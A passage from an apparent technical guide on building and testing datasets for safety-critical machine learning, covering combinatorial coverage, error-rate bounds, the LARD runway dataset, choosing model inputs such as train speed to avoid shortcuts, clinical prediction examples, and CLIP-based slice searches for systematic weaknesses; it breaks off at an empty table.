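Any two columns contain all nine pairs of values, although the table has only 9 of the 81 full combinations. But the only fast approach to a red signal is at dusk in the rain, so a model that failed on fast approaches to red at night would pass. Covering every combination of values for any three features would catch that failure, but it takes more test cases. Twelve features with three values each have 5,940 such combinations, and a thirteenth adds 1,782.

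The work needed to add a thirteenth feature therefore depends less on the number of new pairs than on whether the feature's values occur in ordinary running. If the feature is track condition, most of the 108 new pairs will occur that way, and the railway only has to record them. If it is camera temperature, the railway may have to create some pairs deliberately, for example by heating the camera on a winter night.

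*Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Cody, Lanus and colleagues, 2022) defines coverage as the proportion of valid combinations that appear in the data. It adds that engineers must first divide continuous features, such as speed, into levels. Some combinations are invalid because they cannot occur, such as heavy snow at 30 °C. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) gives an example in which constraints remove 2 of 36 combinations. Engineers should remove only impossible combinations and keep those that are merely forbidden. For example, operating rules forbid a train to pass a red signal at full speed, but the signal reader is needed partly for cases where a train is about to do so.

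How engineers divide a feature also changes which combinations pairwise coverage guarantees, as *M³-Test* (2026) explains for models that answer questions about pictures. If "weather" is one feature with nine values, from light rain to heavy fog, pairwise coverage requires the dataset to include heavy fog at night. If the type of weather and its intensity are separate features with three values each, the dataset could satisfy pairwise coverage without heavy fog at night, because light fog at night, heavy rain at night and heavy fog by day would cover each pair of those values.

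The case for testing small combinations comes mostly from conventional software. According to *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019), combinations of two to four inputs reveal more than 90% of software failures. A conventional program usually fails every time it gets the same inputs, so one test per combination can be enough. A trained network may need several, because it may classify one foggy night image correctly and the next incorrectly.

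Cody and colleagues found some evidence that coverage matters for networks too. They trained a network on upright handwritten digits and tested it on rotated ones, describing each image by four features. Among digits rotated by 45 degrees, the network recognised 49% of those whose pairs of feature values all occurred in the training data, and 18% of those with at least one new pair. But only one of the four features changed much with rotation, and it came from an autoencoder's compressed version of the image. The others described properties that rotation doesn't affect, such as whether a digit contains a closed loop. In early experiments without the autoencoder feature, coverage had no correlation with error.

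A railway example also shows that coverage depends on which labels are listed. *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components* (Sahu and Carlan, 2024) examined a network that marks the track in images taken from trains and trams. The chosen labels gave 714 possible pairs, and the data contained 712 of them (99.7%). Fog was not among the labels. When Sahu and Carlan added artificial fog to the test images, the network's score, which measures how well the marked areas overlap the true ones, fell from 57.68% to 43.87%. The fog was synthetic and covered every image, so the size of the fall is a poor guide to performance in real service, but the almost perfect coverage figure did not reveal the weakness. Sahu and Carlan also point out that a single image is enough for a combination to count as covered. A specification should therefore set a minimum number of separate recordings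 for each pair.

### How many images are enough

That minimum depends on how low an error rate the engineers need to demonstrate. If a model misreads a proportion p of signals, the chance that it makes no errors on n independent images is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 3,000 images, this chance falls to 5% when p is about 0.1%. If the model makes no errors on 3,000 images, the 95% upper bound on its error rate is therefore about 0.1%. As a rule of thumb, the bound is 3/n. To show in this way that a model misreads fewer than one signal in 100,000, engineers would need about 300,000 independent images and no errors.

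The Dataset Definition Standard gives a more general formula, which also works when the test reveals some errors. If the observed error rate is p̂ and the engineers accept a chance δ of being wrong, the upper bound is

p̂ + √((2p̂/n) ln(1/δ)) + (2/n) ln(1/δ).

With no errors in 3,000 images and δ = 5%, this gives 0.2%, which is conservative because it is twice the exact figure.

Claims about separate conditions need more data. If the 3,000 images are divided equally among three levels of light, each level has 1,000 images and a bound of about 0.3%. For a pair of values, such as night and fog, about 333 images give a bound of 0.9%. Adding a feature to the specification does not worsen these bounds, because every image counts towards all the features at once. But a representative set contains less than an equal share of a rare level, and its 60 foggy images would support a bound of only about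 5%.

Making several claims also increases the chance that at least one is wrong. Each 95% bound has up to a 5% chance of being too low, so the chance that at least one of three is too low can reach 15%. To be 95% confident in the bounds for all three light levels together, engineers can limit each bound's chance of being too low to a third of 5%, which raises each bound from 0.3% to about 0.41%.

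All this arithmetic assumes that images are independent, but video frames are not. At 160 km/h, a train moves less than two metres between frames taken 25 times a second, so a model that misreads one frame will probably misread the next. If a model made no mistakes on the 105,352 images of the public French dataset, the bound would be 0.003% if the images were independent, but 0.76% if each of the 393 sequences counted only once.

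The effective number of independent images lies between the number of sequences and the number of images. Statisticians often estimate it as n / (1 + (m − 1)r), where n is the total number of images, m is the number of images per sequence and r is the correlation between errors within a sequence. With 268 images per sequence and a correlation of 0.5, the 105,352 images count as about 780 independent ones, and the bound is about 0.4%. A test without errors gives the engineers no way to estimate r, so counting sequences is safer. Even that count may be too high if the crew filmed many of the sequences on one line in the same week.

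### LARD, a dataset checked against its own domain

The runway images that Cappi and colleagues studied come from LARD (Landing Approach Runway Detection), whose history shows how hard it is to keep a dataset and its specification consistent. *LARD* (Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues, 2023) defines the domain with six parameters. Three give the aircraft's position relative to the runway, and the others are its yaw (nose left or right), pitch (nose up or down) and roll (one wing lower than the other). *LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026) revises all six.

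| Parameter | LARD | LARD 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance before the reference point | About 150 to 5,560 m | 280 to 6,000 m |
| Vertical path angle | 2.2° to 3.8° | 1.8° to 5.2° |
| Lateral path angle | Up to 4° either side | Up to 3° either side |
| Yaw | Up to 10° either way | Up to 24°, or 18.5° within 2,500 m |
| Pitch | −8° to 0° | −15° to +5° |
| Roll | Up to 10° either way | Up to 30°, 15° within 4,500 m, 10° within 2,500 m |

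LARD 2.0 also measures distance from a different point, the start of the runway. LARD measures it from the aiming point, 300 metres further along the runway, so its closest images show the view from an aircraft already over the runway.

Other limits came from Google Earth Studio, the tool the team used to generate most of the images. It could not simulate bad weather or realistic night scenes. Cappi and colleagues did not consider this critical and narrowed the domain to clear daylight. This is legitimate if the landing system is restricted to clear daylight in service. But someone who later reads that "the dataset covers its domain" may not realize that the image generator's limits helped define that domain.

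Within these limits, Cappi and colleagues plotted the aircraft's positions and found that the training images spanned the whole approach cone. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) compared 12,212 training images with the ranges for all six parameters and found that only 7,868 (64%) lay inside. Both findings can be true because images can cover a whole region and also fall outside it. Engineers check for completeness by looking for gaps, so they have to check separately for images outside the ranges.

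Dario and colleagues do not explain why some values fell outside their ranges, but the sampling method is a likely cause. Ducoffe and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the centre of each range, and because a Gaussian distribution is unbounded, some values can land outside. If each parameter were within its range in 93% of images, independently of the others, only 65% of images would satisfy all six ranges, so about a third of the dataset would be outside the domain even though each parameter looked nearly right on its own.

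The 64% also does not account for the definition's requirement for clear weather, which Dario and colleagues could not check because the dataset has no metadata on weather or lighting. They removed the 4,344 images outside the ranges and split the rest between training and validation by runway, because images of the same runway are too similar to be assigned at random.

LARD 2.0 replaces Gaussian noise with uniform sampling within each range, and draws ten poses per runway in each of three distance segments. This covers the edges of the ranges better, but it is not representative of real flights, which presumably cluster around the ideal path. The generator also accepts recorded flight paths, which would suit an operational test better.

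The variety of runways also increased. Ducoffe and colleagues produced about 450 images for each of 32 training runways, as a compromise between collecting thousands of near-copies and the labour of marking the corners of many more runways. LARD 2.0 has only about 30 images per runway from each image source, but it covers close to 980 runways at 260 airports. Its five sources include satellite maps and flight simulators. A model trained only on images from the simulator X-Plane did well on X-Plane images and poorly on images from the other sources, so the image source is itself a coverage feature.

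The plan would have produced roughly 150,000 images, and about 110,000 passed quality control. In some of the rejected images, the camera was inside a hillside, which presumably happens most often at mountain airports. Cleaning can therefore distort proportions that were correct in the plan, so engineers should check the distribution again afterwards. LARD 2.0 still contains only good weather because some of its sources, unlike the flight simulators, cannot produce anything else.

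Bougacha and colleagues also labelled runways for which the aircraft was slightly outside the approach cone, and compared two models. One was trained to detect only runways inside the domain, and it detected 57% of those just outside. The other was trained to detect both kinds, and it detected 95% of those just outside. When only runways inside the domain counted as correct, the second model scored lower (0.63 against 0.70), partly because each detection of a runway just outside counted as a false alarm. Images from beyond the boundary can therefore be useful in training, but developers have to leave them out when they estimate performance inside the domain.

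### Ranges from experts and ranges from records

LARD's ranges come from experts and aviation documents, but even these can be provisional. The 2023 domain excluded an aircraft with its nose 12 degrees to one side, and the 2026 revision includes it. Simple ranges also don't capture relations between parameters. LARD 2.0 adds one such relation by allowing less roll as the aircraft gets closer to the runway, but someone had to identify that relation first.

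The method of Christensen and colleagues, which derives the domain from recorded data, can pick up such relations by itself. Its bell-shaped scores are called kernels. For a new combination x, the score from record i is

aᵢ(x) = exp(−½ Σₖ (xₖ − xᵢₖ)² / sᵢₖ²),

where k runs over the recorded parameters and sᵢₖ is the width of the kernel in each of them. Suppose that a railway has recorded 100 km/h at 10 °C and 140 km/h at 15 °C, and that the widths are 20 km/h and 5 °C. A new condition of 120 km/h at 15 °C scores 0.37 from the first record and 0.61 from the second. The combined score is 1 − (1 − 0.37)(1 − 0.61), or about 0.75.

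The method sets the kernel widths from the spacing of the records, and gives isolated records narrower kernels so that one odd observation does not stretch the domain far. It then uses held-out records to set the threshold, for example so that it wrongly excludes about 10% of valid conditions. Engineers can also supply conditions known to be outside the domain, and the method shrinks the nearby kernels until those conditions score low enough.

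Christensen and colleagues tested this kernel method on two aircraft collision-avoidance systems whose true domains they knew. More than 99% of the test conditions that the method accepted were inside the true domain. But it accepted only 59% of the valid conditions for one system and 46% for the other, because the records did not cover large parts of the domain. In a region that the team had deliberately excluded, the method wrongly accepted 4% of the points, and 0.6% once it had examples from the region. A simpler method, which stretches a surface around all the records, wrongly accepted 55%.

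A railway that used the method to specify its dataset would need records from ordinary service, because a dataset would almost automatically cover a domain derived from it. But even service records leave out rare events, so a domain derived from them would probably exclude fast approaches to red signals, which experts would insist on including. An unsafe practice common enough to appear in the records would also become part of the domain. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge both limits and intend the method to support experts rather than replace them.

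The method also cannot supply a parameter that nobody recorded, because the formula sums only over recorded parameters. If the railway logged only speed and air temperature, two trips at 120 km/h and 15 °C receive the same score, even if the camera's sensor was at 25 °C on one and 65 °C on the other. More trips would cover more combinations of speed and air temperature, but these two trips would still score the same. Somebody has to suspect that sensor temperature matters and start logging it, and the earlier trips will still have no sensor temperature data.

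## Deciding which features the model receives as inputs

Whether the model should receive a covered feature, such as train speed, as an input is a separate decision with its own risks. Covering a feature unnecessarily mostly wastes money, but a model that receives the feature can rely on it, and can then fail when the sensor fails or when the feature's usual relationship to the right answer changes. Many covered features should never become inputs, but the dataset must cover every feature that does, because the model may respond to any value it receives.

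The train already measures its speed, and drivers know it when they read a signal. Including speed as an input would probably make the model more accurate on recordings of normal running, but with a drawback that the accuracy figure doesn't show.

### A fast train and a red signal

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a railway records 10,000 signals in conditions that make them hard to read, and 2,000 of them (20%) are red. Trains brake at the yellow light before a red signal, so only 120 of the 6,000 signals they reach at high speed (2%) are red. Of the 4,000 they reach at low speed, 1,880 (47%) are red.

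Suppose also that a red signal gives a reddish image 80% of the time, and a signal in any other state gives one 4% of the time, whatever the speed. A reddish image then favours red by 20 to 1. Bayes' rule combines this evidence with how common red signals are at the train's speed:

P(red | image, speed) / P(not red | image, speed) = [P(image | red, speed) / P(image | not red, speed)] × [P(red | speed) / P(not red | speed)].

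For a fast train, the odds of red before seeing the image are 2 to 98. Multiplying by 20 gives 40 to 98, or a probability of 29%. A model without speed as an input starts at 20 to 80 and ends at 400 to 80, or 83%. If each model learned these frequencies and output the more likely answer, the results would be as follows.

| | Image only | Image and speed |
|---|---|---|
| Red signals missed by fast trains | 24 of 120 | 120 of 120 |
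| Red signals missed by slow trains | 376 of 1,880 | 376 of 1,880 |
| Other signals read as red | 320 of 8,000 | 85 of 8,000 |
| Overall accuracy | 92.8% | 94.2% |

The model with the speed input misses every red signal when the train is moving fast, including 96 that it could have detected from the image. An engineer who compared only accuracy would still keep the speed input.

The 29% figure is correct for ordinary running. Fast trains produce 331 reddish images, and only 96 of them show red signals, so a system that braked for all of them would brake needlessly 235 times. But in ordinary running, drivers have responded to the yellow light. If a driver has missed it, the train's high speed is no longer evidence that the next signal is clear.

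If the model that reads signals on an automatic train receives the train's speed as an input, one mistake could cause the next. When the model mistakes a yellow signal for green, the train does not brake, and its high speed then makes the model more likely to misread the red signal that follows. Picard and colleagues propose an architecture with two redundant channels for safety. If both channels received the speed, both would be more likely to make the same mistake at the same moment.

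The system could also brake at a lower probability of red, say 10%, so that 29% would be enough to stop the train, but the problem would return with poorer images. If mist weakened the evidence for red to 3 to 1, the probability of red would be 43% without the speed input and 6% with it. With a clear image that favours red by 2,000 to 1, the figures are 99.8% and 97.6%, so speed hardly matters. *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2020) derives a related result for a simplified predictor: when noise obscures the features that cause the label, the predictor gives weight to features that do not cause it. A signal reader with a speed input would therefore probably rely on speed most in fog and at long range.

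Developers of self-driving cars have met the same problem. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025) describes driving models that "drive by inertia", relying on the car's own motion instead of what the cameras show. Such a model may carry on at speed towards a sudden obstacle. *Speed in the Blind Spot* (2026) reports tests of models that take both images and text. Most of them predicted a car's future speed better when given its current speed. When the models were given a wrong speed, scores fell below random guessing. Showing five images in sequence should have made the contradiction easier to detect, but it helped only one model, which still scored below guessing. The result may not carry over to a speedometer wired into a signal reader, since a model may have some reason to rely on a number in its instructions. But it shows that models do not automatically check one input against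 another.

### Weakening the link in the data

Engineers can weaken the shortcut by requiring more recordings of fast approaches to red signals. The next table continues the example by showing how a model that receives the speed as an input would classify a reddish image from a fast train.

| Red share of fast approaches in the training data | Extra red signals to record | Probability of red |
|---|---|---|
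| 2% | 0 | 29% |
| 5% | 190 | 51% |
| 10% | 533 | 69% |
| 20% | 1,350 | 83% |

The answer changes to red once the share of red passes 1 in 21, so even 190 extra recordings would help. Removing the link between speed and red completely requires the same share of red at every speed. Slow trains in the example still meet red 47% of the time, and lowering that to 20% would take 5,400 more slow approaches to signals that aren't red, though these are easy to film, for instance where trains leave stations.

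A cheaper method is to reuse the 120 existing fast approaches to red lights, counting each about 12 times in training. This raises their share of the training data but adds no new places or weather, and the model might memorise those 120 scenes.

Either way, the model will report red more often than is justified in normal operation, so the engineers should record the choice as a deliberate departure from the proportions found in service.

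Speed belongs on the coverage list even if the model never receives it as an input, because speed is still linked to the signal in the data and blur can reveal it. A separate component can use the train's speed and the reported signal to work out when to brake, without speed affecting how the system reads the lamp.

### Must an input be causally related to the answer?

Some safety researchers would exclude the speedometer from the model's inputs on principle. Varshney (2016), in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, compares such exclusions to keeping hydrogen out of an airship, which removes the hazard instead of controlling it. Excluding variables that are not causally related to the outcome prevents the model from learning shortcuts that involve them.

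*Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) adapts ISO 26262, the main safety standard for electronics and software in cars, and adds a requirement that developers must show every feature the model uses to be causally related to its output. For example, the average pixel value of an image would be an unacceptable feature in a pedestrian detector, however strongly it correlates with pedestrians in the data.

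The example shows that Salay and Czarnecki mean a causal relation to the correct answer. Taken literally, their requirement would exclude nothing, since any feature that a model uses affects its output. The direction of the causal relation also matters. The red lamp causes the pattern in the image, so a rule that admitted only causes of the correct answer would exclude the camera. Admitting effects as well would let speed back in, because the danger that turns one signal red also turns the previous one yellow, and the yellow light makes the driver brake.

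A better test is whether the causal link between the signal and the feature will still hold when the system is most needed. Light from the lamp reaches the image through air, lens and sensor, and engineers can study how each of them fails. But a red signal is linked to low speed through the driver's response to the previous signal, and the signal reader matters most when the driver has failed to respond.

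Choosing inputs can satisfy only part of Salay and Czarnecki's requirement. A network that receives just an image can still compute and use the image's average brightness. Salay and Czarnecki suggest tools such as LIME, which helps show what the model used by estimating how much each feature contributed to one prediction. An expert still has to judge whether the important features were causally relevant.

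Some evidence suggests that attention to causes helps when conditions change. *CAFE* (2026) presents a method that uses estimated causal relations to build new inputs from existing ones, and tests it on US census data about income and employment. When the test data came from a different state or a later year, performance fell by 4.9–8.6% with these inputs, 13.2–17.7% with the original inputs, and 22.1–50.9% with inputs built by a method that relied on correlation. These comparisons test whole methods of building inputs, so they do not show what happens when an engineer removes one non-causal variable.

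Excluding non-causal features usually lowers accuracy under familiar conditions. Varshney concedes that accuracy may fall when the training and test data come from the same distribution. *Can predictive models be used for causal inference?* (2023) gives a hypothetical example of predicting lung cancer risk, in which a non-causal model has lower error than a causal one on familiar data but higher error on unfamiliar data. The text experiments in *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data* had mixed results. In one, replacing words that people had not marked as reasons for the label cut accuracy by about 10% on familiar text and raised it by 1.5% on unfamiliar text. In another, accuracy fell on both kinds of text.

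A strict rule also assumes that somebody knows the causes. Even a patient's age, an obvious input to a medical model, can mix several of them. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) found in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that the risk of death predicted by a pneumonia model rose with age but also jumped at 67 and again at 86. They suggest that retirement and changes in health insurance may explain the first jump, and that doctors may treat patients over 85 differently. Either jump could also be an artefact. Age is related to the risk of death, but some of what a model learns from it may reflect American insurance in the 1990s.

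### Asthma and pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, researchers wanted to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method based on a weighted sum of the inputs. AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived, so random guessing scores 0.5.

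A less accurate system that produced readable rules learned that pneumonia patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying. This was true in the data because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment lowered their risk below that of other patients. A model that used the pattern to send them home would have denied them the treatment that lowered their risk.

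Asthma would pass most tests for a good input. Clinicians care about it, it is available when the patient arrives, and it affects how dangerous pneumonia is. But the data recorded patients' risk after treatment, and the hospital needed to know their risk without it.

The researchers could have removed asthma from the neural network's inputs, but they rejected the network because they could not tell what else it had learned. They chose logistic regression instead, because they could see the weight on asthma and change it by hand. Caruana and colleagues later used 46 features of pneumonia patients to train a more accurate model that people could still inspect. It adds up a separate risk curve for each feature, plus a few for pairs of features. The asthma pattern appeared again, along with two others that the researchers had not noticed in the 1990s. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest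 pain also seemed to lower the risk, perhaps because these patients also received earlier or more intensive care. According to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the old neural network had probably learned about chest pain and heart disease too, without anyone realising.

Removing the asthma variable would not have solved the problem. Suppose, with invented figures, that asthma patients make up a tenth of all patients, that 5% of them die with intensive care and 20% would die without it, and that 11% of other patients die. A model with asthma as an input would predict a 5% risk for asthma patients, while a model without it would predict about 10%, the average for all patients. That is still only half the 20% risk they would face without intensive care, which is the figure the hospital needs.

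The model might also recover part of the pattern from related inputs among the 46, such as wheezing. Caruana and colleagues warn that adding or removing a feature changes the curves for correlated features when the model is retrained. A reviewer would then see slightly odd curves for other features, but no asthma curve to object to. This is a good reason to keep a suspicious variable visible during development, even if the final model does not use it.

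In their model, an expert can set the asthma curve to zero or redraw it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. The size of that increase has to come from medical knowledge or other data, because few asthma patients in this dataset went without intensive care.

### When the timing of a test predicts more than its result

Some of the curves reflected what doctors had chosen to measure. For blood urea nitrogen, an indicator of kidney function, a zero meant that nobody had measured it or that staff assumed it was normal. The model predicted a lower risk for these patients, presumably because doctors tend not to order the test for people who look well.

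*Biases in electronic health record data* (Agniel, Kohane and Weber, 2018) compared how well the result and the timing of a laboratory test predicted whether a patient was alive about three years later. The study covered 272 common tests and 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals. Timing meant the hour, the day of the week and the interval since any earlier test of the same kind. For 174 of the tests, the result or the timing improved on a prediction from age, sex and race alone. For 118 of those 174 (68%), the timing predicted survival better than the result did.

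The hour of a white blood cell test can help predict whether a patient survives. Of patients with a normal count from a test at 4 am, 85.4% survived. Of those tested at 4 pm, 93.0% survived with an abnormally low count and 91.4% with an abnormally high one. The hour is predictive because doctors mostly see sick patients in the middle of the night, not because it harms anyone.

A rule that allows only causes of the outcome as inputs would exclude the hour of a blood test. Agniel and colleagues would rather model such information explicitly than discard it. They point out that the white blood cell count is also only a sign of illness, since in a bacterial infection it is the bacteria that make the patient ill. For patients who had two tests of the same kind, combining the results with their timing predicted survival better than either alone for 127 of 210 tests.

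A raised count is a more dependable stand-in than the time of the test, though, because it reflects how the body responds to infection, which is much the same in every hospital. The meaning of a 4 am blood sample depends on when the hospital takes routine samples, which a manager can change in a day. Agniel and colleagues accept that a more complete model of this kind might be useful only at the hospitals they studied.

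### Recent models that depend on clinicians

A warning system is meant to alert staff to dangers they have not yet noticed, so a doctor's suspicion is an awkward input for it. Several recent studies examine how much deployed models depend on doctors' suspicions.

Noori, Boussina and colleagues (2025), in *A global log for medical AI*, recorded the predictions of BEACON, a model that warns of circulatory and respiratory failure in an intensive care unit in Bern. Among patients whose circulation failed within the next eight hours, the average predicted risk fell from 0.18 when the last laboratory measurement was under 2 hours old to 0.01 when it was over 22 hours old. Staff could have taken the lower score as good news when the model only lacked recent data. Patients with older results may have looked healthier at the time, which would justify part of the fall, but hardly a risk of 0.01 so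 soon before circulatory failure.

BEACON's developers had anticipated this problem and tested for it, but found only a minor effect. Their analysis left out moments when measurements of blood pressure or lactate, a substance in the blood that tends to rise when the circulation fails, were missing. A model has to work with old data at those moments, so the test used the same input as the ward but did not cover the condition in which it misled the model.

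The model may also influence its own inputs. In the four hours after a circulatory alarm, the chance of a lactate test was 74%, compared with 60% at randomly chosen times. Noori and colleagues caution that doctors may have ordered the tests because they saw the patient getting worse. If alarms do prompt tests, the model gets more recent data on patients who trigger one, which may raise their scores, but not on patients whom both the doctor and the model miss.

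The software company Epic's first model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, used antibiotics as predictors, although a doctor who prescribes them often already suspects an infection. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, list this among the possible reasons for the model's poor performance. They tested the second version in four US health systems, where its AUC was 0.82–0.92. When they counted only predictions made before doctors had ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, the AUC was still 0.80–0.90. More than 100 organisations were still using the first version in August 2025.

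A sepsis model's measured performance can depend on which orders researchers treat as the sign that clinicians suspect sepsis. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) reports that AUC fell little or not at all when researchers kept only predictions made before orders for cultures and antibiotics. Under one definition of sepsis, however, keeping only predictions made before the first lactate order lowered the AUC to 0.75, although a second performance measure rose.

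Other researchers deliberately use staff behaviour as an input. *Enhancing prediction of inpatient deterioration by combining clinical and nurse concern features* (2026) describes the CONCERN project, which treats patterns in how clinicians use the hospital's computer systems as valuable predictors. Nurses may notice subtle changes before the vital signs show them, and may find it hard to justify their concern to others. A model that turns their behaviour into a warning could help them, and this is a reasonable use of a proxy as long as everybody knows that the score partly reflects nurses' concern. The model offers less protection to a patient no nurse is worried about.

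*Machine Learning Models for the Early Real-Time Prediction of Deterioration* (2025) takes the opposite approach, using only four vital signs, which monitors record automatically without staff having to examine the patient. Its best model reached an AUC of 0.81. The model predicts a different outcome from those in the other studies, so comparing its AUC with theirs would not show how much accuracy it lost by restricting its inputs.

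Developers may not be able to remove every trace of doctors' decisions from a model's inputs, even when they try. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* describes a model whose developers first filled in missing test results with estimates. They acknowledge that the prediction model could still partly detect which tests doctors had ordered.

### Questions for each candidate input

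The questions below start with the ones that take engineers the least effort to answer. The question about accuracy gain comes last because a feature can greatly improve accuracy by giving the model a shortcut.

1. *Will the model have the same quantity, equally fresh, when it must answer?* Epic's second sepsis model gives unreliable scores in a patient's first hour if no blood count is available. Wong and colleagues had to exclude 30% of sepsis cases at the University of Michigan for this reason. For a signal reader, a visibility figure that a weather service corrects the next day would be available in training but not on the train.

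2. *By what mechanism is the input connected to the right answer?* The engineers should write down each step and mark any that depends on what a person does. They should also ask whether the input helps the model interpret its other inputs or mainly tells it which answer to expect. In the formula for the fast train, these are the two factors on the right-hand side.

3. *Does the connection hold at other sites and times?* Engineers can compare the share of red signals at each speed on several lines. *Causally-Guided Diffusion for Stable Feature Selection* (2026) proposes choosing inputs that keep both the average error and its variation between environments low. Wong and colleagues found large differences between sites even after each had adjusted the model to its own patients. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one health system would have had to raise the alarm at a score of 14 and another at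 37.

4. *What happens if the input is wrong or missing?* A failed sensor may report zero, which the model could mistake for a stationary train. *CausalVAD* (2026) describes a stress test that sets a car's speed input to zero or to 100 metres a second. Engineers should decide beforehand what counts as passing, such as reading the signal correctly or reporting that the inputs disagree. One remedy is to hide the input at random during training so that the model learns to manage without it. *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (2025) credits an earlier driving model, ChauffeurNet, with doing this for the car's past motion.

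5. *How much does the input improve the model, and where?* Engineers should train the model with and without it and compare the errors separately in the cases where the usual connection breaks. For speed, those are fast approaches to red signals, and the comparison is impossible unless the dataset contains enough of them.

Exposure time is useful to compare with speed because the camera can report it with every image and it affects how a pulsing lamp appears.

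| Question | Train speed | Exposure time |
|---|---|---|
| Available? | Yes, although wheels can slip | Yes, from the camera |
| Mechanism | Mostly the driver's response to the previous signal | Determines whether a pulsing lamp can look dark |
| Stable? | Varies with speed limits, timetables and driving | Similar wherever the camera and its settings are the same |
| If wrong | A false high speed makes red seem less likely | The model may trust a poor image or distrust a good one |
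| Gain | Higher average accuracy in the example, but every fast red missed | Unknown, and worth measuring on short exposures |

Given these answers, engineers should keep speed out of the signal reader's inputs but could reasonably try including exposure time. A model given an exposure time of only a millisecond could treat a dark lamp as weak evidence that the lamp was off. But if the crew filmed most of the red signals at night, when exposures are long, exposure time could become a shortcut too. The dataset would then also need red signals filmed at short exposures.

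## Testing which features the trained model responds to

Once engineers have trained a signal reader, they can start measuring which features matter instead of guessing. The simplest measurement is the error rate for each slice, which is a subset of the data defined by feature values, such as night images with rain. Engineers should use validation data for this and keep the test data unseen until the end.

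A difference in error rate between two slices of the data doesn't show which feature caused it. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that trains run more slowly in fog and the model misreads 1% of signals in clear air and 10% in fog, whatever the speed. The error rate would then be higher for slow trains than for fast ones, even though speed has no effect on the model's errors.

| | Errors in clear air | Errors in fog | All errors |
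|---|---|---|---|
| Slow trains | 6 of 600 | 40 of 400 | 46 of 1,000 (4.6%) |
| Fast trains | 9 of 900 | 10 of 100 | 19 of 1,000 (1.9%) |

The model misreads signals more than twice as often on slow trains, although speed has no effect. Even if high speed doubled the error rate in both kinds of weather, fast trains would still have a lower overall error rate, at 3.8% against 4.6%. Engineers can avoid this mistake by comparing fast and slow trains at the same visibility, if the dataset includes visibility.

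### A search along named dimensions

Few image datasets come with metadata for every feature of interest, and a dozen features produce too many combinations to inspect by hand. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues, 2025) automates most of the work. Experts first choose the dimensions to examine, ideally from the operational design domain. CLIP, the caption-trained model, then labels each image along those dimensions, for example as showing a person with or without a hat. The program SliceLine searches for labels, and pairs of labels, on which the tested model has an unusually high error rate. Finally, the method corrects for CLIP's labelling mistakes.

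Nine yes/no dimensions give 162 slices, counting each single value and each pair of values from different dimensions. If engineers tested each slice at the 5% level, about eight would look weak by chance in a model with no real weaknesses, so they should confirm any finding on new images.

SliceLine ranks a slice by both its error rate and its size. If e is the error rate in the slice, ē the average error rate, and s the slice's share of the data, the score is

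α(e/ē − 1) − (1 − α)(1/s − 1).

Gannamaneni and colleagues set α to 0.95. A slice that holds 10% of the data and has twice the average error rate scores 0.5. A slice that holds 2% and has three times the average error rate scores −0.55, so it ranks lower even though the model does worse on it. Fast approaches to red signals made up 120 of the 10,000 cases in the earlier example, so their error rate would have to exceed 5.3 times the average for the slice to score above zero. Engineers should therefore directly check the slices they already know to be dangerous, whatever their rank.

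The correction matters because wrong labels make slices look more alike than they are. Suppose a signal reader misreads 6% of signals in rain and 1% in dry weather. Of the images that CLIP labels as rainy, 60% really are, and of those it labels as dry, 95% are. The error rate will then appear to be 4% in rain (0.6 × 6% + 0.4 × 1%) and 1.25% in dry weather. If p₁ and p₀ are the two proportions of correct labels, and e₁ and e₀ the two observed error rates, the corrected rate for rain is

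[p₀e₁ − (1 − p₁)e₀] / (p₁ + p₀ − 1) = (0.95 × 4% − 0.4 × 1.25%) / 0.55 = 6%.

This is exact only if the model does equally well on rainy images whether or not CLIP detected the rain. That is doubtful, because heavy rain is probably easier for CLIP to detect and harder for the signal reader. Gannamaneni and colleagues found that the assumption sometimes fails. They give a fuller formula with extra terms, but leave those terms out in practice because estimating them takes too much human effort.

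They first tried the method on CelebA, a collection of 202,599 photographs of celebrities' faces, using an image classifier that should have labelled every photograph "person" and did so for 94.44% of them. The seven worst slices all involved hats, and the classifier had often labelled those photographs "artifact" instead. CelebA comes with human labels for features such as hats and beards, so they could compare the estimates with the true error rates.

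| Slice | Error rate with CLIP's labels | After correction | With CelebA's own labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hat, female | 38% | 61% | 69% |
| Hat, young | 34% | 54% | 50% |
| Hat, no beard | 33% | 69% | 51% |
| Hat, not smiling | 36% | 60% | 45% |

CLIP's labels underestimated the weakness in every row. The correction brought the estimate closer in the first two rows, but overshot by 18 points in the third and made the estimate worse in the fourth. Gannamaneni and colleagues would rather overestimate a weakness than underestimate it, which is reasonable when the next step is to look at the images. The correction also removed a misleading result. Without the correction, the worst slice was people with hats and pale skin, but CLIP labels pale skin too unreliably to support that result.

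Some of the error comes from the classifier's training labels rather than its ability to recognize images. Some photographs of people in its training data are labeled as the objects they wear or hold, so "artifact" is a less strange answer for a photograph of a hat than it seems.

### Pedestrians on roads and railways

Gannamaneni and colleagues then examined three models that detect pedestrians. The next table gives the worst of the top five slices for each model. An error here means the model missed a person or marked the wrong area.

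| Model and images | Average error rate | Worst slice | Corrected error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
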